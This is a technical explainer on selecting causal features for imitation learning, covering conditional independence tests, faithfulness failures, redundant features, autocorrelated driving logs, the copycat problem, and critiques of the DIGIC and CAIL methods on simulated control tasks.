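Linear tests can go badly wrong when the expert's rule is not linear. Suppose the driver slows down whenever the car strays from the middle of the lane, to either side, and a dashboard gauge that the driver ignores responds in the same way:

$$A = X_3^2 + N_A, \qquad X_1 = X_3^2 + N_1.$$

Left and right deviations cancel, so a linear fit on $X_3$ cannot predict the slowing. The true cause, $X_3$, has a partial correlation of 0 with the action, while the gauge has a partial correlation of $2/3$. A linear test would therefore discard the cause and keep the gauge, which is a spurious feature.

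*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proposes the generalized covariance measure, which replaces the straight lines with any regression method. To test the gauge, one predicts both the gauge and the action from $X_3$, multiplies the two prediction errors in each recording, and checks whether the average product is too far from zero to be chance. A flexible regression removes $X_3^2$ from both variables, leaving only unrelated noise terms, so the test correctly discards the gauge. The regressions do not have to be very accurate. Under some mild technical conditions, it is enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$.

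In an example from Shah and Peters, two variables are independent given $Z$, but both become noisier when $Z$ is large. Large prediction errors therefore occur together, so a test for any kind of dependence between the errors would falsely detect a link. The average product of the errors is zero, so a measure based on it correctly finds no link. But because this measure uses only the average product, it cannot detect that $X_3$ causes the driver to slow down, since slowing on the left cancels slowing on the right. A user who suspects such an effect can also test $X_3^2$ or other transformed features, provided the choice of transformations does not depend on the data.

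Kernel tests use a formula for the similarity of two data points, called a kernel, to check a very large family of functions at once without listing them. The test in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (Zhang, Peters and colleagues, 2012) is based on a theorem that generalizes partial correlation. $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ exactly when no function of $X$ and $Z$ is correlated with any function of $Y$ and $Z$ after we subtract from each what $Z$ predicts about it. Averin and colleagues put the computing time at the order of $n^3$, so a test on 10,000 frames takes about $10^{12}$ operations. Versions that approximate the kernel with random features take time that grows roughly in proportion to $n$.

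No test works without assumptions if the features held fixed are continuous. Shah and Peters prove that a test whose false alarm rate stays below 5% for every continuous distribution also detects any given dependence less than 5% of the time. He and Sutherland (2026) explain in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* that the dependence can be hidden in fine details of the conditioning variable, such as its last digits. A usable test must rule out such cases, for instance by assuming that the relationships are smooth enough for a regression to learn, so choosing a test means assuming something about how the expert decides.

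This difficulty does not arise when the features held fixed take only a few values, because one can split the recordings by value and run an ordinary independence test on each part. At the junction, this means one table for red lights and one for green. A chi-squared test compares the counts in such tables with those expected under independence, and a result above 6.0 here is significant at the 5% level. The invented counts give exactly 0 for billboard and braking given the light, and 665 for light and braking given the billboard.

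### Inverse covariance for yes-or-no features

The inverse covariance matrix also works at the junction, even though all three variables are binary. The light has a correlation of 0.8 with the billboard and 0.92 with braking. The correlation between the billboard and braking is 0.736, exactly $0.8 \times 0.92$. The light therefore accounts for all of that correlation, and the inverse matrix has a zero for the pair.

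This is not true of all binary data. In *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, Loh and Wainwright (2012) computed the inverse covariance matrix for four binary variables linked in a chain and found zeros for exactly the unlinked pairs. When they joined the ends of the chain to make a ring, the inverse had no zeros. They then added the product of two opposite variables as a fifth variable, and the entry for the other two was zero again.

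A second junction shows why products help. The light is red half the time, a pedestrian is waiting half the time, and the two are independent. The driver brakes if the light is red or a pedestrian is waiting. A roadside sign, which the driver ignores, lights up when both are true, but shows the wrong state 10% of the time. With $L$, $P$ and $A$ equal to 1 for red, waiting and braking, the driver's rule is

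$$A = L + P - LP.$$

A linear regression on the light, the pedestrian and the sign has no term for the product $LP$. It gives the sign a weight of $-0.38$ because the sign approximates that product. Adding $LP$ as a fourth input makes the rule exactly linear in the inputs, and the sign's weight falls to zero.

Loh and Wainwright prove that including the right products always restores the zeros between variables that their method leaves unlinked. But the method starts from the graph and adds links until every loop of more than three variables has a link across it, so it cannot be used to find an unknown graph. Another of their results suits imitation better because it concerns one variable at a time. If the action has at most $d$ neighbors, it is enough to include the products of every group of up to $d$ features. Any rule based on $d$ binary features is a weighted sum of such products, so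 a regression on all of them gives the spurious features no weight.

The number of terms grows quickly, from 78 with 12 features and at most two causes to 166,750 with 100 features and at most three causes. Features with more than two values need additional terms. Chen and colleagues instead train a neural network to supply the extra variables, which keeps their number manageable, but Loh and Wainwright's guarantee no longer applies.

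### Searching for the boundary

The most direct search tests whether each feature is independent of the action given all the others. With $p$ features this takes only $p$ tests, but each test conditions on $p-1$ features, which *Recursive Causal Discovery* (2024) points out as a drawback. With 50 binary features, each test conditions on 49, which have about 560 trillion possible combinations of values, so hardly any two recordings would share one.

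The Grow-Shrink algorithm runs more tests but holds fewer features fixed in each. *Learning general conditional independence structures via the neighbourhood lattice* (2022) gives a version that searches for an action's boundary as follows.

1. Start with an empty set $M$.
2. Test every feature outside $M$ for independence from the action given $M$.
3. Add all the features that fail the test, meaning those that still carry information about the action.
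4. Repeat the previous two steps until a round adds nothing.
5. Go through the features in $M$ one at a time. Remove a feature if it is independent of the action given the rest of $M$.
6. Return $M$.

Suppose the recordings at the first junction also show whether the car's radio is on, which is unrelated to the light, the billboard or braking. The first round tests each of the three features with nothing held fixed. It adds the light and the billboard, because both predict braking, and leaves out the radio. The second round tests the radio again with the other two held fixed, and again leaves it out. The shrinking phase removes the billboard, because it doesn't help predict braking once the light is known, and keeps the light. The search takes six tests and never holds more than two features fixed.

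Growing takes at most $p$ tests per round, and shrinking takes one test for each feature in $M$. Averin and colleagues therefore estimate that the total number of tests is proportional to $p$ if the number of rounds stays small. In the worst case, each round adds a single feature, and growing alone takes $p(p+1)/2$ tests, or 1,275 for 50 features. The PC algorithm, which estimates the whole graph, can need far more, because its number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of links per variable.

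Grow-Shrink relies more heavily on faithfulness than the direct search does because it starts from an empty set. For example, an operator might press a button when exactly one of two lamps is lit, with each lamp lit half the time, independently of the other. The operator then presses the button half the time whether or not the first lamp is lit, and the same is true for the second lamp. Each lamp alone is therefore independent of the button, so Grow-Shrink adds neither in its first round and stops with an empty set. Testing each lamp given the other would have found both.

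### If the recording contains an effect of the action

All of this depends on the features coming before the action. Suppose the recordings of the first junction also include the car's brake light, logged just after the driver's decision, and a diagnostic code for a wiring fault that can switch the brake light on by itself. The fault occurs at random and has no connection with braking:

$$\text{traffic light} \to \text{braking} \to \text{brake light} \leftarrow \text{wiring fault}.$$

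The brake light now belongs to the Markov boundary of braking because it is an effect of braking. The fault belongs too, because it also affects the brake light. On approaches with a green traffic light and a lit brake light, the driver must be braking if there is no fault. If there is a fault, the brake light gives no information about braking, and the driver is braking only 4% of the time, as at any green light. The fault code therefore helps predict braking once the brake light is known, although the driver is unaware of the fault and the code does not predict braking on its own.

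The linear formula gives the same result. If a later variable depends on the action and a feature $H$, each with weight 1, and its noise has variance 1, then the entry for $H$ and the action is 1, even if the expert ignores $H$.

A policy trained on this boundary would fit the recordings better than one that uses only the traffic light. But it could copy the brake light whenever there is no fault, and it would fail on the road as de Haan and colleagues' Model A did.

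Independence tests can sometimes show that a variable is an effect. The fault and braking are independent until one takes the brake light into account, which happens only if the brake light is a common effect of the two or is downstream of such an effect. Without the fault code, though, the traffic light, braking and the brake light form a simple chain, and the data fits an arrow in either direction between braking and the brake light. *Salesforce CausalAI Library* (2023), which documents a software package that includes Grow-Shrink, warns that the algorithm does not sort the boundary into causes, effects and other causes of those effects.

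### Time stamps and past observations

Time stamps solve the problem if they are precise enough. They must show when each value came about, because two values in the same row of a data file may come from different moments. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) had to account for this in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*. Their records of 2,901 US companies list corporate actions and financial figures by quarter. A figure from the end of a quarter may reflect an action taken during that quarter, but a figure from the start cannot. They dated every figure to the start of the quarter, which ruled out any effect of an action on a figure in the same row.

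A driving log allows the same correction. The learner can replace the current row's brake light with the previous row's, which reflects the previous action and cannot be an effect of the current one. The previous brake light still predicts braking well. If the traffic light keeps its color from one row to the next 90% of the time, the driver brakes in 84% of the rows that follow a lit brake light and 16% of the others. But given the current traffic light, the driver brakes in 96% of rows at red and 4% at green, whether or not the previous brake light was lit, so the test discards the previous brake light. This calculation assumes that the driver's lapses of attention are independent from row to row. A lapse that lasts for several rows acts as a hidden cause of all the actions during it, and the previous action then helps predict the current one even when the traffic light is known.

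Some experts use their previous action when choosing the next one. A driver who avoids jerky movements may keep a foot on the brake partly because it is already there. The previous action is then a direct cause, and the method correctly keeps it, even though a policy given this input can still learn to rely on it too much.

Past observations are also necessary when the expert reacts with a delay. If a driver takes half a second to respond and the log has ten rows per second, the direct cause of braking is the traffic light's state five rows earlier. A recording with only the current row omits that cause, and other features may then enter the boundary in its place. Including ten earlier rows avoids this but turns 12 features into 132 candidates, many of them nearly identical to the same feature in adjacent rows.

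A feature can also precede the recorded action and still result from the decision behind it. For example, drivers lift their foot off the accelerator before they press the brake. If the log records the action as starting when the brake pedal moves, the accelerator position comes earlier and so looks like a legitimate input. It also predicts braking better than the traffic light does, because it shows whether the driver noticed the light. The solution is to record the action as starting at the first sign of the driver's response, and to count lifting the foot as part of the action.

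## When do the independence tests pick the wrong features?

Even if the recording contains everything the expert reacted to, the tests may drop a direct cause or keep a spurious feature. This can happen when the data contains an independence that the causal graph does not imply, which violates the faithfulness assumption. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that the models that violate it have measure zero, meaning that a model with parameters picked at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of violating it. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) calls this perhaps the strongest and most common defense of faithfulness.

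### Effects that cancel out

Averin and colleagues give a recipe for a violation, which is easy to translate into driving. Suppose that fog, $F$, makes a driver brake harder but also thins the traffic, $T$, which lets the driver brake less:

$$T = -F + N_T, \qquad A = F + T + N_A.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $A = N_T + N_A$. Fog cancels out, so it is independent of braking even though it is a direct cause. If the driver gave fog a weight of 0.99 instead of 1, fog and braking would be correlated. But if fog and both noise terms have variance 1, the size of that correlation is only 0.007. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would need about 157,000 recordings to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

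In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) studied how common such near-violations are. They generated random graphs of ten variables, each with about two neighbors, and picked the weights uniformly between −1 and 1. The smallest partial correlation that the graph did not force to be zero was below 0.1 in nearly all the models, below 0.01 in about 90% and below 0.001 in about 70%. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.01 takes about 78,000 recordings. Excluding small weights helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, where the many routes between two variables can cancel. Chen and colleagues cite this paper for the measure-zero argument, although most of the paper is about why that argument is not enough when data is finite.

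These figures apply to searches for the whole graph, and imitation requires much less. Uhler and colleagues note that the problem would not arise if the order of the variables were known, because one would only have to check whether each weight is zero. In imitation the action comes last, and the method doesn't need to know the rest of the order. In one of Uhler and colleagues' graphs, one variable affects eight others, which all affect a tenth. With a threshold of 0.01, their bound implies that more than 99.99% of models have a near-violation. The bound includes 1,032 ways for a partial correlation to vanish, but 1,016 of them occur in tests that hold the tenth variable fixed. If the tenth variable is the action, the method never runs those tests. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an algorithm finds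 the correct graph despite a violation because it never runs the one misleading test.

The direct search tests each feature with all the others held fixed, so it misses a cause only if the expert gives it little weight or the other features nearly determine it. Small weights are not a serious worry. If the expert uses three causes that are unrelated to one another, with weights picked uniformly between −1 and 1, there is a 3% chance that at least one weight is within 0.01 of zero, and a policy that leaves out such a cause does almost as well.

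Grow-Shrink starts from an empty set, so effects can cancel in some of its tests. In the fog example, it adds traffic in the first round and leaves out fog. In the second round, with traffic held fixed, the partial correlation between fog and braking is 0.58, so Grow-Shrink adds fog. It cannot recover in this way when no feature is informative by itself, as with the operator who presses a button when exactly one of two lamps is lit. If there are three lamps and the operator presses the button when an odd number are lit, even testing the lamps in pairs would fail. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) uses a noisy rule of this kind to show where a weaker form of faithfulness fails, but adds that such rules may be uncommon in nature.

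### Exact copies

Redundant features are a more serious problem. The measure-zero argument relies on treating a model's parameters as random, but engineers often build systems in which one variable determines another exactly. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) describes the usual pattern as a chain $A \to B \to C$ in which $A$ determines $B$. Conditioning on $A$ makes $B$ constant, so $B$ looks irrelevant to $C$ even though it is the direct cause.

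At the junction, the timer in the signal box determines the color of the light, and once either is known, the other adds no information about braking. A search that tests each with the other held fixed therefore discards both, and the policy loses the traffic light as an input. Grow-Shrink would keep only one of the two, and which one would depend on the order in which it examined them.

The tests can also pick the wrong features when one variable is an average of others. Suppose a log contains the speeds of all four wheels and a speedometer reading that is their average, and the driver looks only at the speedometer. The wheel speeds determine the reading, so the reading looks redundant once they are known. *Factored space models* (2024) uses an average to show that, when some variables determine others, generally no causal graph matches all the independences in the data.

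A rescaled copy shows what this does to a policy. Let $X_3$ again be the car's distance from the middle of the lane, and let $X_2$ be a display that the driver ignores. In the training city,

$$X_2 = 1.5\,X_3, \qquad A = 2X_3 + N_A.$$

If $X_3$ has variance 1, the covariance matrix of the two features is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $1 \times 2.25 - 1.5^2 = 0$, so it has no inverse, and neither does the larger matrix that includes the action. The inverse covariance method cannot start. Every policy of the form $w_3X_3 + w_2X_2$ with

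$$w_3 + 1.5\,w_2 = 2$$

fits the recordings equally well. One of them uses only $X_3$, with a weight of 2. Another uses only $X_2$, with a weight of 1.33.

In a second city, the display shows half the distance instead of 1.5 times it. The policy that uses only $X_3$ still outputs $2X_3$. The policy that uses only $X_2$ outputs $1.33 \times 0.5\,X_3 = 0.67X_3$, so it steers back toward the middle a third as strongly as the expert.

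A common way to make such a matrix invertible is to add a small constant to its diagonal. This lets the software run, but here it gives $X_3$ a weight of about 0.62 and the display a weight of about 0.92. The display looks like the stronger cause only because its numbers are larger. In the second city, this policy outputs about $1.08X_3$, roughly half of what the expert would do. Rescaled features also caused most of the misses in Chen and colleagues' tests.

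As with the billboard that always matched the light, more recordings from the same city cannot resolve the tie.

### Near-copies and sample size

Suppose the display is slightly noisy, so that $X_2 = 1.5X_3 + \delta$. The matrix now has an inverse, and with unlimited data the tests would keep $X_3$ and discard $X_2$. But they have to base that decision on the tiny part of $X_3$ that the display does not already reveal. If $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.01, the variance of that part is

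$$1 - \frac{2.25}{2.25 + 0.0001} \approx 0.000044.$$

Since the driver gives $X_3$ a weight of 2 and $N_A$ has variance 1, the partial correlation between $X_3$ and steering is about $2\sqrt{0.000044} = 0.013$. Reaching 80% power takes about $7.85/\rho^2$ samples, where 7.85 is the square of $1.96 + 0.84$, the normal cutoffs for a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

| Standard deviation of $\delta$ | Partial correlation of $X_3$ and steering | Independent samples needed |
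|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 450 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 44,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0013 | 4.4 million |

With 1,000 samples and a standard deviation of 0.01, the test detects the true cause only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an irrelevant feature. The direct search discards both features at least 88% of the time.

A steadier expert makes the task easier. If the standard deviation of the driver's noise were 0.1 rather than 1, about 450 samples would be enough instead of 44,000. But steady experts also make the features more redundant, because their past actions shape those features. If a driver always slows to the same speed at the same distance from a red light, speed and distance nearly duplicate each other in the recordings.

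With 50 spurious features and independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter level of 0.1% lowers that chance to about 5%, but it raises the number of samples needed in the near-copy example from 44,000 to 96,000. Averin and colleagues consider correct test decisions the most fragile assumption of causal discovery in practice, and the one the analyst can do most about.

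### Ten thousand frames may be worth two hundred

All of these sample sizes assume independent samples, but consecutive frames of a drive are nearly identical. *Assessing time series correlation significance* points out that the standard correlation test is overconfident when consecutive observations depend on each other. An old correction by Bartlett, which *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* reviews, estimates the loss. For two unrelated series in which each value depends on the past only through the previous value, with lag-one correlations $a$ and $b$, the effective number of samples is

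$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.98, then 10,000 steps carry about as much information about the correlation as 202 independent samples. At ten frames per second, 10,000 steps is about 17 minutes of driving.

Ignoring this persistence produces false alarms. With 10,000 steps, the usual test flags any correlation above about 0.02, but two unrelated series this persistent typically have a chance correlation of about 0.07, so the test would declare a link 78% of the time instead of 5%. *History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships* (2024) simulated pairs of unrelated series and found that the false alarm rate rose steadily with their persistence. The problem worsens quickly as the lag-one correlation approaches 1. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) calculates that persistence multiplies the variance of an estimated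 correlation by 9.53 when both series have a lag-one correlation of 0.9, and by 19.51 at 0.95.

The power of a conditional test depends on the persistence of the prediction errors, which are what remains of the feature and the action after subtracting what the other features predict. If the driver's errors are independent from frame to frame, then $b = 0$ and the test loses no power, however slowly the scene changes. If the display's noise and the driver's errors both have a lag-one correlation of 0.98, the test needs about 2.2 million frames, or 61 hours of driving, to separate the cause from the copy in the near-copy example.

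### The copycat problem

The expert's previous action is nearly the same as the action the policy has to predict. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the resulting failure the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer past actions from its input. In their example, a policy that repeats the previous action waits at a red light and never drives off.

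Wen and colleagues looked for this behavior in six simulated robot tasks, using policies that received the current and the previous observation. They measured how well nine past actions predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the expert. Clones that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to earn less reward, and in a running task some clones never left the starting position. Deleting past actions from the input does not reliably prevent this, because policies commonly learn to recover them from past observations, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports.

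Independence tests handle the simplest version well. Suppose the driver in the earlier recording of 1,000 frames, with ten spells of braking, brakes exactly when the light is red, which is half the time. In about 500 frames, the driver was not braking in the previous frame. The light is red in ten of those frames, and the driver brakes in exactly those ten. This would almost never happen if braking did not depend on the light, so the test keeps the light. Once the light is known, the previous action adds no information about whether the driver brakes, so the test discards it and the policy cannot copy it.

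This result fails if the light is recorded with even a small error. Suppose the software that reads the light from the video gets the color wrong in 5% of frames, at random. When it reports green, the driver brakes 72% of the time if the previous action was braking and 0.1% of the time if it was not. The previous action now carries a lot of information that the recorded light lacks, so a correct test keeps it, even though it is the input the policy is most likely to misuse.

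Past observations can also make the current one redundant. In a simulator without randomness, the previous state and the previous action determine the current state exactly. If the recording includes all three, the current state looks irrelevant to the expert's action once the other two are known, even if the expert reacts only to the current state. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) lists such deterministic systems among the cases where faithfulness can fail, along with variables that are almost indistinguishable because they lie close together on a grid.

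It is unclear how much of the trouble with long histories comes from copying. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained almost 200 robot diffusion policies with different amounts of history and data. When data was scarce, longer histories hurt performance on two of three tasks that did not need them. The drop shrank as data increased, and on one of the two tasks it was no longer statistically significant with the largest dataset. Better network design also helped. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting and write that nobody has yet rigorously established whether causal confusion explains failures in diffusion policies. Park and Levine's simulated arms failed even with unlimited fresh data, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation. According to *BPP*, long histories also contain irrelevant patterns other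 than past actions.

### Why no test is safe for all data

A better test would not solve all of these problems. Shah and Peters proved that a test valid for every continuous distribution is no better than a random guess at detecting any dependence. This result holds at every sample size, even when the data are restricted to a bounded range, and does not depend on faithfulness.

Ordinary independence is easier to test than conditional independence, because one can shuffle the values of one variable and check whether its relationship with the other is stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data. Shuffling fails when a third, continuous variable must stay fixed, because hardly any two recordings share the same value of it. Collecting data until the answer looks clear does not solve the problem, because a 2026 extension of the result, cited by He and Sutherland, covers tests that may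 stop at any time.

A valid test therefore needs knowledge from outside the data, such as how a feature behaves given the others. An engineer who knows exactly how the billboard responds to the traffic light can generate artificial billboard colors and check whether the real ones predict braking any better. This is the approach He and Sutherland describe, but they warn that if the rule is estimated, errors in the estimate may lead the test to report a link that does not exist. Without such a rule, the analyst has to assume that the relationships are smooth, which no one can confirm from the recordings alone.

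### A difficult test on company records

Most tests of causal discovery use simulations, where the correct graph is known. CauFin, a benchmark by Jonnalagedda and colleagues, uses real records of 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. It covers 71 types of corporate action, such as taking on debt, and 11 financial items, such as revenue. Three annotators who had not seen the data judged which actions directly affect which items. Their judgments gave 222 direct pairs and 429 that were not direct.

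The main score is the probability that a method ranks a direct pair above one that is not direct for the same action, so guessing scores 0.5. Six discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700. Simple cross-correlation, which only measures how strongly an action correlates with a later financial figure, scored 0.824.

That gap makes the discovery methods look worse than they are. A high score may mostly reflect which financial items tend to have direct causes, because ranking each pair by how often the annotators had linked its item to other actions scored 0.860 without any company data. When Jonnalagedda and colleagues removed this effect, cross-correlation scored 0.643 and the best discovery method 0.579, a difference within the margin of error. The discovery methods did not score highest on either measure, even though the researchers had tuned them on the correct answers.

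In another experiment, more relevant to feature selection, they tested each pair while holding fixed all the other direct causes that the annotators had identified. If the labels are right and complete, this should remove indirect links and keep direct ones. Instead, the score fell from 0.647 to 0.533 on the unscaled figures, and between 64% and 83% of the detectable links that were not direct survived, depending on data preparation. A flexible test based on decision trees also separated the pairs less well after conditioning. So the algorithms' choice of which variables to hold fixed was not the only problem.

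Several features of the data help explain this. For the median action, 89% of occurrences fell in the same quarter as another action by the same company, which makes their effects hard to separate. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation required about 752 occurrences of an action, and 40 of the 71 actions had fewer. Because financial items persist from quarter to quarter, the 89,931 company-quarters were equivalent to between 3,645 and 58,452 independent observations, depending on the item. Label errors may also contribute, since the annotators agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. Jonnalagedda and colleagues say that their finding is not an impossibility result.

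CauFin is only indirect evidence about imitation because its causal arrows run from actions to later outcomes, while imitation requires finding which financial figures led a company to act. But driving logs and hospital records also contain rare actions, persistent variables and events that arrive together, so similar difficulties are likely.

### What to check before trusting the selection

The analyst can look for redundancy before running any independence test. For each feature $X_j$, one predicts it from all the others and records $R_j^2$, the share of its variance that they explain. In a linear model, the number of independent samples needed to detect it as a cause is roughly

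$$n \approx 7.85\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\theta_j^2\,\sigma_j^2\,(1 - R_j^2)}\right),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the expert's weight on the feature, $\sigma_j^2$ the feature's variance and $\sigma_A^2$ the variance of the expert's noise. In the CauFin data, the highest $R^2$ among the financial items was 0.83, which makes the second term about six times as large as it would be for an unrelated feature. In the near-copy example, $R^2$ is 0.99996 and the factor is about 22,500. The prediction should use a flexible regression, because a linear one can miss exact relationships such as the one between the timer and the light. Jonnalagedda and colleagues recommend dropping or combining features that nearly determine one another. For imitation, knowledge of what the expert could see should decide which one to keep, since combining a cause with its copy would leave the policy partly dependent on the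 copy.

Next, the analyst can estimate the effective sample size from the persistence of the prediction errors and use it in place of the number of frames. Bartlett's formula is only approximate, so a second method is useful. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), a study of conversations between people and chatbots, combines a similar formula with resampling of whole conversations and treats results as reliable only if they pass both. With demonstrations, the analyst would resample whole drives or whole patients, because resampling single frames would treat near-duplicates as independent evidence.

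Artificial features and effects show how the test behaves on the actual recordings. Replacing a feature with the same feature from an unrelated drive keeps its persistence but breaks any link to the action, so a test at the 5% level should flag it about 5% of the time. To measure power, one can change the recorded actions so that they depend slightly on a chosen feature, then count how often the test detects the dependence. Jonnalagedda and colleagues got the figure of 752 occurrences by adding artificial effects to the company data in this way.

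The analyst can also rerun the whole selection on, for example, 100 resampled sets of drives and count how often each feature is selected. If the traffic light is selected in 98 of them, its selection is unlikely to be due to chance. If some runs select the distance and others select its display, or if both are often dropped, the two cannot be separated using these recordings. A stable result can still be wrong. In the exact-copy example, the version with a constant added to the diagonal would give the display the larger weight in all 100 runs.

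## Did the method work on simulated control tasks?

Chen and colleagues tested their method, DIGIC, on six simulated control tasks. In a changed environment, its policies generally earned more reward than policies trained by ordinary behavioral cloning. This is weaker evidence for causal discovery than it looks, because of the two spurious features used in the test. One is a constant, which anyone could discard without causal reasoning. The other is apparently an exact rescaled copy of a real input, and independence tests can't distinguish such a copy from the original.

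### From recordings to a mask

DIGIC works on a batch of $N$ recorded moments, in five steps.

1. A neural network takes the observation and the expert's action and computes extra variables from them. These play the part of the products in Loh and Wainwright's theory. The features, the action and the extra variables together form a vector $v_i$ for each moment.
2. The program estimates the covariance matrix of these vectors.
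3. It inverts the matrix.
4. It reads off the action's row, which has one entry per feature. An entry of zero means no direct link to the action, and the pattern of entries gives the mask.
5. The policy network receives the observation multiplied by the mask and learns to predict the expert's action.

Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the cloning loss. To use the policy, Chen and colleagues compute the mask once from a batch of training data and keep it fixed. The final choice of features therefore depends on that one batch, no matter how long the recordings are.

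The formula they print for the second step is

$$\hat\Sigma = \sum_{i} v_i v_i^{\top} - \Big(\sum_{i} v_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i} v_i\Big)^{\top}.$$

The last term should be divided by $N$. The omission is probably a misprint, and it does no harm if every variable averages zero in the batch, but otherwise it matters a lot. In the lane-keeping example, the driver steered by the distance from the middle and ignored a noisy dashboard reading, so the steering row had entries of −2 for the distance and 0 for the reading. Suppose the reading is always one unit too high and the steering always has a constant pull of one unit. In a large batch, the printed formula makes the two entries equal (both −0.5, apart from an overall scale), so the ignored reading looks as important as the distance.

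### What the training loss rewards

With $m$ for the mask, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid m \odot o_i),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. This is the ordinary cloning loss with a masked input, and it has no term for the causal graph. At the first junction, with its 1,000 approaches, the best policy for each mask has the following loss:

| Features the mask lets through | Loss |
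|---|---|
| Traffic light | 0.168 |
| Traffic light and billboard | 0.168 |
| Billboard | 0.390 |

The loss rises sharply if the mask blocks the light, but stays the same whether or not the mask blocks the billboard. In a real sample, the mask that lets both through would have a loss about 0.001 lower, because two features can fit a little more of the noise.

So only the matrix inversion can steer the method toward the right graph, and it gives the right answer only if the extra variables are the right ones. The training loss does not reward finding them. At the second junction, for example, the roadside sign that the driver ignores gets a zero entry only if the matrix includes the product of light and pedestrian. Constructing that product would not improve the loss, because the policy network can already learn the driver's rule from the two causes, whether or not it also receives the sign.

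The extra variables could even add false links, since the network computes them from the action as well as the features. Suppose one of them were close to the sum of the steering and the dashboard reading. The best linear prediction of steering would then be that variable minus the reading, so the reading would get a large entry even though the driver ignores it. Loh and Wainwright's result for a single variable avoids this problem by using products of the other variables only.

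Chen and colleagues present DIGIC as a framework that can use other discovery algorithms, and Grow-Shrink or a kernel test would fit. These objections apply to the version they tested. A version that ran discovery first and trained the policy afterwards would avoid them.

### Putting the graph into the loss

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Dynamic Causal Relations*, also train everything together, but they do include the graph in the training objective. Their method, CAIL, learns a few candidate graphs (three in most experiments) over the state variables and actions. A second network uses the history so far to select mostly one of them, since a doctor, for example, may weigh symptoms differently as an illness progresses. Information passes between variables along the arrows of that graph before the policy chooses an action.

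The objective penalizes every arrow, rules out loops, and adds the task of predicting the next state. At the junction, even a small penalty would break the tie. At 0.01 per feature let through, the penalized loss would be 0.178 with the light alone and 0.188 with both features. But the penalty must not be too large, because the light reduces the loss by only about 0.53 for a policy with no other input. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, weights above 0.1 did remove real links, while weights between 0.00001 and 0.001 worked about equally well.

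They checked the graphs on simulated oscillators that influence one another through known links. The scoring is the same as in the CauFin benchmark, where guessing scores 0.5. CAIL scored 0.95, 0.98 and 0.91 with 5, 10 and 50 oscillators, while the best competing method scored 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63. When the links changed over time, CAIL's scores fell to between 0.72 and 0.82.

However, CAIL's score on the ten oscillators depended heavily on how many times information was passed along the arrows, a design choice that has nothing to do with the oscillators. It scored 0.98 with two rounds and 0.59 with three. So even an objective with explicit graph penalties did not reliably produce the right graph, which makes it hard to trust an objective without them.

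CAIL's policies did about as well as the same network without a graph. On three small grid-world tasks, the average rewards were 0.286, 0.949 and 0.876 with the graph and 0.287, 0.946 and 0.874 without it. Similar rewards are to be expected in the original domain, where irrelevant inputs do little harm if there is enough data. Zhao and colleagues did not test new domains. They aimed to explain which inputs a policy uses, and they write that they are not trying to discover the causal relations behind real-world data.

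### The six tasks

Chen and colleagues tested DIGIC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated control problems. Three are fairly simple: Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft). The other three, Hopper, Ant and Half Cheetah, are walking robots. The researchers trained the policies on demonstrations from one domain, with two kinds of spurious feature added to the observations, then ran them in that domain and in another where the added features followed a different rule. They ran each policy for 100 trajectories and repeated the whole procedure ten times per task.

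Chen and colleagues compared DIGIC with behavior cloning and with de Haan and colleagues' method, using the expert and a random policy as reference points. In the original domain, DIGIC mostly matched the expert. In the changed domain, it generally got higher rewards than both other methods. De Haan and colleagues' method transferred better than behavior cloning but failed on some tasks. Chen and colleagues report the rewards only as training curves, so the size of DIGIC's advantage is hard to state.

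De Haan and colleagues' method is not a strong baseline here. It tests candidate masks and keeps those whose policies earn the most reward or agree best with the expert. That works for a brake indicator, which becomes misleading as soon as the policy takes over from the expert. But a rescaled copy of a state variable stays accurate within the same domain, whether the expert or the policy is in control. If the search ran in the training domain, policies using the copy would have earned as much reward as policies using the original, so the search could not have distinguished them.

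### A constant and a rescaled copy

Chen and colleagues add features following the design of Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*. In that design, the expert receives only the original state variables, while the learner also receives a number identifying the environment and multiples of some of the state variables. In Lunar Lander, for example, the multiplied variables are the craft's rate of rotation and two signals that show whether each leg is touching the ground.

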